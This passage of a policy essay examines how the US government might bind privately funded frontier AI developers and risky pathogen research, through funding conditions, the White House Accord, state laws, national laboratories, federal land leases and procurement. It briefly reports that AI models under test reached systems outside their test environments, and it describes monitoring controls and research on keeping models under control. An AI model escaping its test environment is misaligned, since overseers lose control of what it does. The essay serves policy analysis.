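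After fourteen years of successive policies, the White House still needs Congress to bind a laboratory that doesn't take federal funding. The policy states in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research by all US entities requires "additional statutory action", and it leaves the options for privately funded work to a group of officials from several agencies.

The government also chose not to use some of the leverage it has. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern abroad. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in the laboratory. A university group could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that designs viruses, but not to make one of those viruses if that work met the definition of DGOF research.

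Many university groups working on AI and biology depend on federal grants, so a funding condition on computational work could have been effective there. The policy instead directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to bring agencies together to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration is also promoting AI to speed up science through its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025. That may have made the administration reluctant to add restrictions, though the policy gives no reason for exempting computational work.

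### The dispute over the new rules

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*. Nextgov quotes his three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for how they do so. According to the translated *Science* report, he also argued that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work.

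Under the 2017 system, the department that wanted to fund a project also judged whether it was too dangerous. A single body for all agencies should be less attached to any one agency's projects, but it isn't independent of government. The funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts. It makes recommendations, while the agencies award the money.

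Lipsitch, now at Stanford, was less satisfied than he had been in 2024. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint is that nobody can yet tell which experiments the policy will stop. He has spent years asking for stricter controls, so he is unlikely to be objecting to oversight itself.

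Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, telling Reardon she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. In the translated report, she adds that scientists can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy lets researchers stop and report surprises, but failing to recognise an unexpected DGOF result can itself lead to penalties, so her worry is reasonable even for scientists who mean to comply.

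The American Society for Microbiology, a professional body, has a related objection. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training for safe research rather than risk banning work that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Whatever the administration intended, a university may refuse to let its scientists do harmless experiments near the boundary if that boundary is vague and crossing it could mean losing five years of funding. The universities that receive the most federal money have the strongest reason to be overcautious. A privately funded company doing the same experiments has no such reason. Some of the research could move to places where the government sees less of it, although there is no evidence yet that this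 has happened.

### What had appeared by December 2026

The independent review body was due within 90 days of the policy, by 18 October. Agencies' guidance to institutions was due within 120 days, by 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Neither the review body nor NIH's guidance appears to have been announced by early December. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, was still advising institutions to watch for guidance when its entries ran up to 16 November. That was a day before the 120-day deadline, so the list alone can't show that NIH missed it.

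NIH said in its July notice about the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the projects it had flagged and suspended would stay paused until both its guidance and the review system were in place. Some researchers have now waited well over a year to learn whether their work is dangerous.

The strategy for privately funded research is even later. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement one, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to do so. Nearly nine months after that deadline, the 2026 policy still described action on private research as something for officials to explore, which suggests they had not finished the strategy.

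The government has acted on one part of the order, and that part does affect private companies. The order called for better screening of purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers don't unknowingly sell someone the parts of a dangerous pathogen. NIH issued guidance on a new national screening policy on 13 November 2026. From 13 July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's list, federally funded recipients must buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that follow the policy. From 11 October 2027, the same will apply to benchtop machines that make them. Even a supplier with no federal grants will have to follow the policy if it wants to keep selling to federally funded laboratories.

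## The view that only legislation can bind privately financed AI

In its 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research, the White House acknowledged that it would need a new statute to stop all such work by people the government doesn't fund. Some people draw a similar conclusion about frontier AI, where private money pays for nearly everything. Their argument has three premises:

1. A funding condition binds a recipient only when refusing the money would cost it more than complying.
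2. Frontier AI developers do not need public money.
3. Government has nothing else to offer or withhold that matters enough to them.

If all three are true, government can only bind these companies by law.

The first premise is the compliance test for a recipient that can openly refuse. The second fits the finances of a company like Anthropic. The third is much easier to doubt. For example, government also buys AI and could attach safety terms to its purchases. Anyone who finds a benefit that developers couldn't do without can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion.

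The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* covers both fields and comes close to this argument. It says that American rules on screening DNA orders have improved practice in federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier. It also calls the governance of frontier AI "too dependent on voluntary restraint", because competition pushes companies to weaken their own safeguards. It faults the United States for having no comprehensive federal law that requires outside audits and review before release, or that lets officials stop a deployment. Competitive pressure is a good reason to distrust pledges, but it doesn't show that every other kind of leverage would fail.

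Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is more sympathetic to "soft law", meaning guidelines and standards that no court enforces directly. He accepts that weak enforcement is a problem, but expects AI governance to rely on soft law because legislatures move more slowly than the technology. He has suggested that funders, insurers and others could enforce it indirectly. NIH, as a funder, enforces the NIH Guidelines in roughly this way.

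### What the government has obtained by asking

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

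This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and the order sets no penalty for declining to take part. In the compliance test, *L* is therefore close to zero, while *C* includes a possible month's delay. A company might still agree because it wants the NSA's help in finding weaknesses or hopes to prevent stricter rules.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus in Congress, criticised the order for what it still allowed companies to release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but stresses how much machinery it creates. Congress could build on that machinery if it later made the tests compulsory.

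The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached systems outside their test environments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts. Those three companies signed, along with Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

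- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This goes beyond the June order, and a company that did all of it well would be safer. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document neither names the auditors nor sets detailed standards for what they must test. A signatory could hire a sympathetic auditor, limit what it examines and still claim to have kept its commitments.

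Even those present disagreed about how much they had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On 3 December officials met the signatories again and set dates. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carries a Reuters summary of the White House statement. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The companies committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by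 then to review compliance.

The wording is weakest for the board reviews, because a company can aim to hold a meeting without holding it. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against for that month.

### If a signatory does nothing

The Accord itself provides no remedy. Mondaq confirms that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no certification process. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed the December deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president, who might act against it by other means.

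The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, might be able to enforce the Accord. It can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. If a signatory told customers in January that an outside auditor was monitoring its models, but had never hired one, the case would be fairly simple. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses, would be much harder. The December dates therefore make the promises somewhat easier to enforce.

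But this route depends on deception, so a company that publicly withdrew from the Accord and stopped making claims about it would probably be safe. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks it. The company would therefore lose far less than a university that loses its grants.

Signatories also have to consider what Congress might do if they fail. The Accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Voluntary schemes often work better when companies fear a harsher alternative. If so, the Accord gets part of its force from the prospect of legislation, which helps the case for legislation more than it hurts it.

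Self-regulation can also break antitrust law if competitors agree on how to run their businesses. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development. A company following a statute would have a better defence than one following an agreement with its rivals.

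### Laws that apply whoever pays

The European Union and several American states already have laws that bind frontier developers regardless of who funds them. The table gives the main terms of three of these laws. The operation counts in it measure the total calculations used to train a model, which is a rough guide to the model's capability.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
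| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | For most models: technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. For systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report before releasing a new model and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. Larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for larger developers |
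| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. Crowell & Moring also mention new California laws, signed in autumn 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors. These laws address a gap in the Accord, since the public learns little from an audit if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

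California's SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework, much as the Accord leaves companies to design their own controls. But once the company publishes the framework, the state attorney general can seek a fine if the company doesn't follow it, even if the company receives no government grant and hasn't misled a customer.

The state laws also reverse the pattern in biosafety, where NIH's rules cover universities but leave out many companies. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the richest companies but almost no universities, because universities can't afford to train models that large.

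A law still needs a penalty that matters, and the compliance test applies here too, although a company can't avoid a legal duty by turning down money. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million roughly every twelve minutes. A $1 million fine is probably enough to make it publish a document, because publishing is cheap and many developers already do it. But if its framework required it to delay a model for a month, and the delay cost it just 1% of a month's revenue, it would lose about $37 million by complying. A single $1 million fine would not make compliance worthwhile, even if the state were certain to catch a breach.

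The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its previous year's turnover. For Anthropic, that is about $138 million based on 2025 revenue, and the maximum in 2027 would be at least $1 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which could cost a developer far more. A developer could escape these penalties by leaving Europe, but it would lose its European customers.

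Congress is considering penalties on a similar scale. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $10 million per day for each violation, with criminal liability for wilful ones. A developer that ignored an order for a month could therefore be fined $300 million for a single violation.

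### Slow statutes and outdated rules

The usual objection to legislation is that it takes too long. Congress failed to extend the recombinant DNA rules to industry in the 1970s and has not yet passed a law governing frontier AI. By contrast, the administration got companies to agree on dates for an auditor and minimum standards within two months of the Accord.

States have sometimes moved quickly. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. But Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a House committee without opposition and then died after the White House told the state Senate's leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill's failure and its sponsor's later defeat of a sitting state senator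 in a Republican primary.

Funding conditions are not always faster to put in place than legislation, as the long delay to the 2026 pathogen policy showed. NIH suspended grants quickly, but suspending grants is a different task from writing sensible rules.

A more serious worry is that a law will tie government to technical details that soon become outdated. Mondaq makes this point about rules that try to prescribe every safeguard. The thresholds in the table illustrate the problem. As developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations could become as dangerous as one that exceeded the threshold when the law passed. Cheaper chips could also bring many ordinary models over the threshold.

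Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Companies can update their own standards faster than a legislature can, but they can also weaken them just as fast.

Supporters of legislation can fairly reply that a law can set the duty and leave the details to a regulator. Under the EU Act, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. California has been more cautious, asking a state department to recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Belfer Center favours a similar system,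 in which government defines the safety outcomes and licensed private auditors enforce them. Bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, would supply technical standards.

This would give a statute much of the flexibility of the NIH Guidelines, but Congress would have to state plainly what the regulator may do, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. Private auditors would also share a weakness of biosafety committees, whose members often work for the institution they review. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer, and a licence helps only if the government is willing to revoke it.

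### Federal pre-emption

States have passed most of the American laws that bind frontier developers, but Congress can override (pre-empt) them. The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued at a panel in Washington on 1 December that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is reasonable for AI laws in general, but less persuasive for frontier laws whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

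Congress has so far passed no statute pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

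The broadband provision is itself a funding condition, attached to federal grants that might make states drop their AI safety rules. The federal government has no grants that would make AI companies accept such rules.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws without Congress. But the administration can still pressure states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

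As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws described above. If Congress imposed strong federal duties at the same time, developers would still be bound by law. The danger for supporters of legislation is that a weak federal law would displace stronger state ones.

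In November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, proposed turning this ban into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, so the bill's chances have improved. But they will have 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and they are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, binding federal duties are unlikely before 2029.

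## The view that public compute and national laboratories can carry safety conditions

Even without a new law, the executive branch controls several things that frontier developers want. The Department of Energy owns former nuclear sites with power lines, water and room for power stations. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and employs people who know how to build them. The national laboratories have decades of experimental data that no company can collect from the internet, and secure buildings in which to use it.

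The government could grant access to any of these on safety terms, much as NIH attaches terms to its grants. This is more likely to work than offering cash. A $10 million grant would matter little to Anthropic, but the company can't buy nuclear weapons designs at any price, because the law keeps them secret. Such benefits are so hard to replace that *L* in the compliance test can be large even when they cost the government little.

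### Public compute for researchers

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and allocates to users. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It offers time on supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, along with computing credits and other help from companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The European Union's AI factories offer scientists, start-ups and small companies time on supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 similar chips.

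xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, roughly 37 times as many as Isambard-AI and eight times as many as JUPITER. The chips are not identical, so these ratios are rough, and companies have since built larger clusters. Public machines also divide their time among many projects, while a developer can use most of a cluster for one training run. The EU plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but companies will probably have moved further ahead by the time they open.

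The body that runs a public machine decides who can use it and for what, and can cancel the time of anyone who breaks its rules. Losing that time would hurt a doctoral student who has no other way to get hundreds of chips, but it wouldn't affect a frontier developer, which doesn't use these machines. The NAIRR pilot even relied on contributions from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they could stop contributing if the government asked for safety terms they disliked.

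Conditions on public compute could still be useful in biology, where the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research exempts most computational work. If a university group wanted to train a model that designs viruses, a public compute programme could require it to remove the most dangerous training data or limit who can download the model. Many academic groups would have to agree because they couldn't afford to train such a model elsewhere.

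NAIRR could also distribute models. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, suggested in testimony to a House committee that NAIRR host American open-source models, which would make them cheaper for researchers and small firms to use (Fist, 2025). The government could then refuse to host a model that failed a safety test, although Fist did not propose this. The developer would lose some convenience and publicity, but anyone could still download the model from another site.

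Public compute also helps governments test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has had priority access to the national computing resource, so it can run experiments without renting machines from the companies whose models it studies. This gives the government better information about developers but no extra power over them.

### AI Forge

In 2026 NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's main funder of speculative research, announced AI Forge, a programme of university grants that also involves CAISI. The grants are for research on how models work internally, how to keep them under control even if they pursue harmful goals, and how to make them resistant to deliberate attacks.

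Stephen Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes DARPA's terms. Each project lasts a year and receives from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expects to limit key staff to American citizens and permanent residents. Universities must share the resulting intellectual property with the other members of a forum that includes frontier AI companies, preferably under a licence that lets anyone use it. DARPA told universities not to respond if they won't accept shared ownership.

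These are ordinary funding conditions, and they will probably work on universities that want the money. But they don't apply to the companies whose models the research is about. A frontier developer in the forum can use or ignore a new method for controlling models without owing the government anything. The government could have asked for a modest commitment in return, such as a promise to test successful methods on commercial models, which would at least have applied to a company that trains frontier models.

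### National laboratories and CAISI

Frontier developers do deal directly with the government through partnerships with national laboratories and testing agreements with CAISI.

| Arrangement | What the developer gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, from 2024 | Scientists' help in testing how models affect work in biology laboratories; a prestigious user | OpenAI's reasoning models, running on a supercomputer for the nuclear weapons laboratories |
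| Anthropic and NNSA, from 2024 | Nuclear experts' tests of Claude, and help in building a filter for dangerous questions | Early knowledge of what Claude can do, and a filter that other developers could copy |
| Genesis Mission agreements, from December 2025 | A chance to work with the laboratories' scientists and data | Companies' models, chips and engineers for scientific research |
| CAISI testing agreements, from 2024 | Free testing by government experts | Access to major models before and after release |

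All four arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. If a developer stopped cooperating, the government could withdraw its help, but the arrangements give it no power to fine the company or keep a model off the market.

Los Alamos National Laboratory depends on OpenAI more than OpenAI depends on it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer that scientists at the three weapons laboratories share. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, the laboratories would lose a useful tool, although another developer could probably replace it. OpenAI would lose some prestige and very little revenue. It also has its own reason to want strict security terms, because it is putting a valuable model on someone else's computer.

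Anthropic depends on NNSA for knowledge it can't buy. To find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which answers are correct and which details matter, and much of that information is classified. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the filter it developed with NNSA could tell worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. As a condition of further help, NNSA could, for example, require Anthropic to use the filter on every model it releases.

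But a developer needs NNSA only if it wants to know how dangerous its model is, so a careless company can skip the test and avoid the condition. If Congress required every developer to pass a test for nuclear risks before releasing a model, they would all need NNSA, and *L* would be the revenue from the model. The government's classified knowledge would therefore give it much more leverage with a statute than without one.

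CAISI has a similar problem. It needs companies to give it access, and companies agree partly because its experts find faults they have missed, at no charge. In 2025, for example, CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. Companies would have less reason to keep giving access if CAISI started asking them to delay releases.

In a 2026 report, IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing some of its staff inside frontier companies. It also recommends that CAISI sign contracts for specific safety work, such as computing time for teams that study how to make models behave as intended, or better systems for monitoring models. These contracts would carry real funding conditions, because CAISI could stop paying a company that didn't do the work. But the four big data-centre builders spend $84 million in about an hour. With that budget,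 CAISI could fund some useful projects that companies would otherwise neglect, but it couldn't persuade them to change how they run the rest of their business.

The national laboratories' scientific data may offer more leverage. Congress ordered a plan to form a public-private consortium and train scientific models on that data, according to a summary of federal notices published alongside NNSA's *Request for Proposals* for a data-centre site. NNSA has separately asked companies and universities how it could use advanced AI in its work on nuclear weapons and on stopping their spread.

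The Department of Energy could release data only to developers that store it securely and let the government test any model trained on it. After a breach, it could withhold future data, but it couldn't easily take back the old data because the model would already have learned from it. A contract could require the developer to delete the model. There is some precedent for this, as the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete algorithms that they built with improperly obtained data. The condition would matter most to companies that sell scientific models, since a developer that earns its money from coding tools could do without the data.

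### The lease terms of January 2025

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which attached safety duties to leases of federal land. The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites where private companies could build data centres large enough to train frontier models. The companies would own the data centres and were to have them running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

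This is the closest that American AI policy has come to a biosafety funding condition. A company that wanted the site would have had to accept terms in its lease or contract, including duties to:

- follow government-approved standards for protecting equipment, data and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to cooperate on research and evaluations of models' national-security and other significant risks;
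- report who was investing in the project, and limit the involvement of anyone the government considered a security risk;
- where appropriate, give the government access to models for national-security work at market rates or better.

Biosafety conditions come with a grant, but a tenant under this order would have received no subsidy. It would have had to pay fair market rent, buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, and cover the government's costs for environmental reviews. In return, it would have got land suitable for a huge data centre and priority for federal permits. Those benefits could be worth billions of dollars to a company that couldn't get power elsewhere, but almost nothing to one that already had a good site.

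The duties applied only to models that a company trained, ran or stored at a federal site. If a developer had trained one model at a federal site and another at its own data centre in Texas, the evaluation agreement would have covered the Texas model only if the developer also ran or stored a copy at the federal site. The order therefore lacked the institution-wide reach of the NIH Guidelines.

This narrower reach does little harm to evaluations if the developer runs its best models at the site. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the government can learn about all of them by testing one. Security is harder because a thief who can't break into the federal site can steal the copy in Texas instead. Protecting one building achieves little unless the developer also protects the others, and laboratories that share a corridor have the same problem.

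The evaluation duty was also weaker than review by a biosafety committee, which can refuse to approve an experiment. The order required developers to cooperate with tests but set no standard that a model had to meet. If the tests showed that a model could help people make weapons, the developer could have released it anyway without breaking this duty.

The order left most penalties to be set in the leases, but it directed the Department of Defense to issue rules, with "appropriate penalties", on protecting computing hardware at its sites, and the Department of Energy to impose much the same rules where the law allowed. Both departments could leave out lease terms they thought would harm national defence or the public interest, so a reluctant official could have dropped the safety duties without waiting for a new president.

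President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the Department of Energy had asked for lease proposals at Savannah River, Oak Ridge or Paducah. We therefore cannot know whether developers would have accepted the order's duties in return for the land.

### What federal sites offer now

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked Biden's order, offers developers more and requires less of them. A data-centre project can qualify if its main backer commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Qualifying projects can get faster environmental reviews, federal land and financial support. The order doesn't require developers to let the government evaluate models, but it doesn't prevent agencies from adding that requirement, since it lets them decide which terms are appropriate for each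 site.

Three large projects on Department of Energy land have gone furthest:

| Site | Lead company | Planned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Consortium led by SoftBank | 10 gigawatts |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 gigawatt |

The Ohio figures come from Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. In South Carolina, NNSA has selected Amentum to negotiate a lease but has not granted one (NNSA, 2026). MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the project has yet to pass safety and security reviews and obtain permits, so Amentum could still fail to get the lease.

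None of the three companies is a frontier developer, although SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. In July 2026 Brookfield was still talking to companies that might use its site, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). A safety term in Brookfield's lease would bind Brookfield, but it would bind the company training models there only if the lease required Brookfield to put the same term in its contracts with users.

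The Department of Energy's announcement of the Kentucky project, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), describes jobs, electricity prices and winning "the AI race" but mentions no AI safety terms. The eventual lease could include some, but the department evidently didn't think they would help promote the project.

The government has published much more about its terms at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it invited bids in September 2025 for about 245 acres. Under the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), a tenant takes the land as it is and can't sublet it without the department's written approval. Officials can enter the property at reasonable times. Bidders must disclose foreign connections and go through a security review. The government can end the lease early in circumstances the lease will define.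 The tenant must then clear the site at its own expense, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings without paying for them.

These are ordinary terms for a landlord, but they could enforce a safety condition very effectively. Brookfield estimates that about 30% of the $100 billion for its Kentucky project will go on construction and power equipment, and the rest on servers, chips and other contents. If the project's lease had the Oak Ridge terms, early termination could cost the owners structures worth up to $30 billion, nearly two-thirds of NIH's annual budget. They could probably move the chips, but that would take time and interrupt the work of every company using the site.

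The government has this leverage only after a company has built something. Before signing, a bidder can choose a private site, so it will accept safety terms only if they burden it less than giving up the government site would. Bidders know their position weakens once construction starts, so they and their lenders will want a lease that the government can end only for a few clearly defined breaches. If officials want breach of a safety duty to be one of them, they have to insist on it before signing.

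The federal sites also have drawbacks that limit how much officials can ask for. The law firm Perkins Coie warns bidders about the sites' nuclear history and possible contamination. At Paducah, the government expects the clean-up to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. Construction of the data centre should finish in 2031, too late for a developer that needs more computing in 2027. Officials can improve the offer by combining land with other benefits. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, for example, presents the Oak Ridge lease as a possible route to a partnership with the national laboratories.

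A lease can outlast an executive order, and NNSA's leases at Savannah River could run for up to 50 years. If a company had signed a lease on the January 2025 terms, Trump's revocation of the order would not by itself have cancelled the company's duties, though a sympathetic department could have agreed to waive them. Long leases are a problem if those signed now contain no safety terms. Tenants would have to obey any new law, but without one, a later administration might have to wait until the 2070s to change the contracts.

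### Faster permits in return for security

IFP had proposed a clearer bargain before Trump revoked Biden's order. In his April 2025 testimony, Fist supported leasing Department of Energy land as "Special Compute Zones". The government would exempt some early or low-impact work from environmental review, including projects on land that construction had already disturbed. It would also set new security requirements to protect data centres from foreign governments that might try to steal models or sabotage machines.

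A developer might well agree to this, because it also wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and that benefit reduces *C*, the net cost of complying. But it has less reason to pay for protection against the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, so without a condition it may spend too little on security.

Nobody yet knows exactly what the requirements should be. In June 2025, IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* stated that no data centre used for AI training could reliably withstand even routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. IFP asked the Department of Defense to build a research cluster where engineers could test better protections. Its 2026 report again recommends security guidelines for model weights, with a trial in a government facility. Such a trial would make a later condition cheaper to meet, since developers could copy a design that worked.

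Trump's July 2025 order went ahead with the faster permits but imposed no matching security duty. That weakens the bargain for any later government, because a company that already gets a quick environmental review has no reason to accept security standards in return for one. Officials would have to offer something new or threaten to slow reviews again, which would be unpopular with an industry that has already planned around the faster ones.

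The bargain would also leave out much of what people mean by AI safety, because strong security doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model itself. Fist argued that tests before release are probably not enough to prevent this kind of harm, because other developers will soon publish models with the same abilities. He preferred that companies warn the government about new risks and help repair vulnerable software before attackers can exploit it.

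Those warnings depend on someone testing the models first, so his argument supports evaluation duties more than it might seem. According to Turner's newsletter, the research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best freely downloadable models were about four months behind the leading commercial ones. A lease that required early testing could give hospitals, banks and power companies some of those months to prepare.

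## The view that government purchases, loans and shareholdings can replace grants

A developer that has no use for federal land may still want the government as a customer. Federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, about sixteen times NIH's budget. The government can also lend money, guarantee loans made by others and buy shares. On this view, a company that sells a lot to the government would accept safety terms to keep the business, much as a university with a lot of grants accepts terms to keep its funding.

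Procurement conditions can cover everything a company does, much as the NIH Guidelines cover a whole institution. Since August 2020 agencies have generally been unable to contract with a company that uses certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese manufacturers, even if it uses the equipment only for private customers. A similar clause could require an AI developer to test every frontier model it trains, including models it never sells to the government.

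The government can therefore attach conditions to its purchases, but it is less clear whether frontier developers need the sales, or whether the government would use them to ask for more safety. In 2026 the Department of Defense put more pressure on an AI supplier than any agency had before, with the aim of removing the supplier's restrictions.

### From solicitation to debarment

A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to sell to government. Suppose an agency wants to buy a chatbot for its staff and to be told of any serious security incident within 72 hours. It puts the reporting requirement in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Bidders certify that they can comply, and the requirement becomes a clause in the winner's contract.

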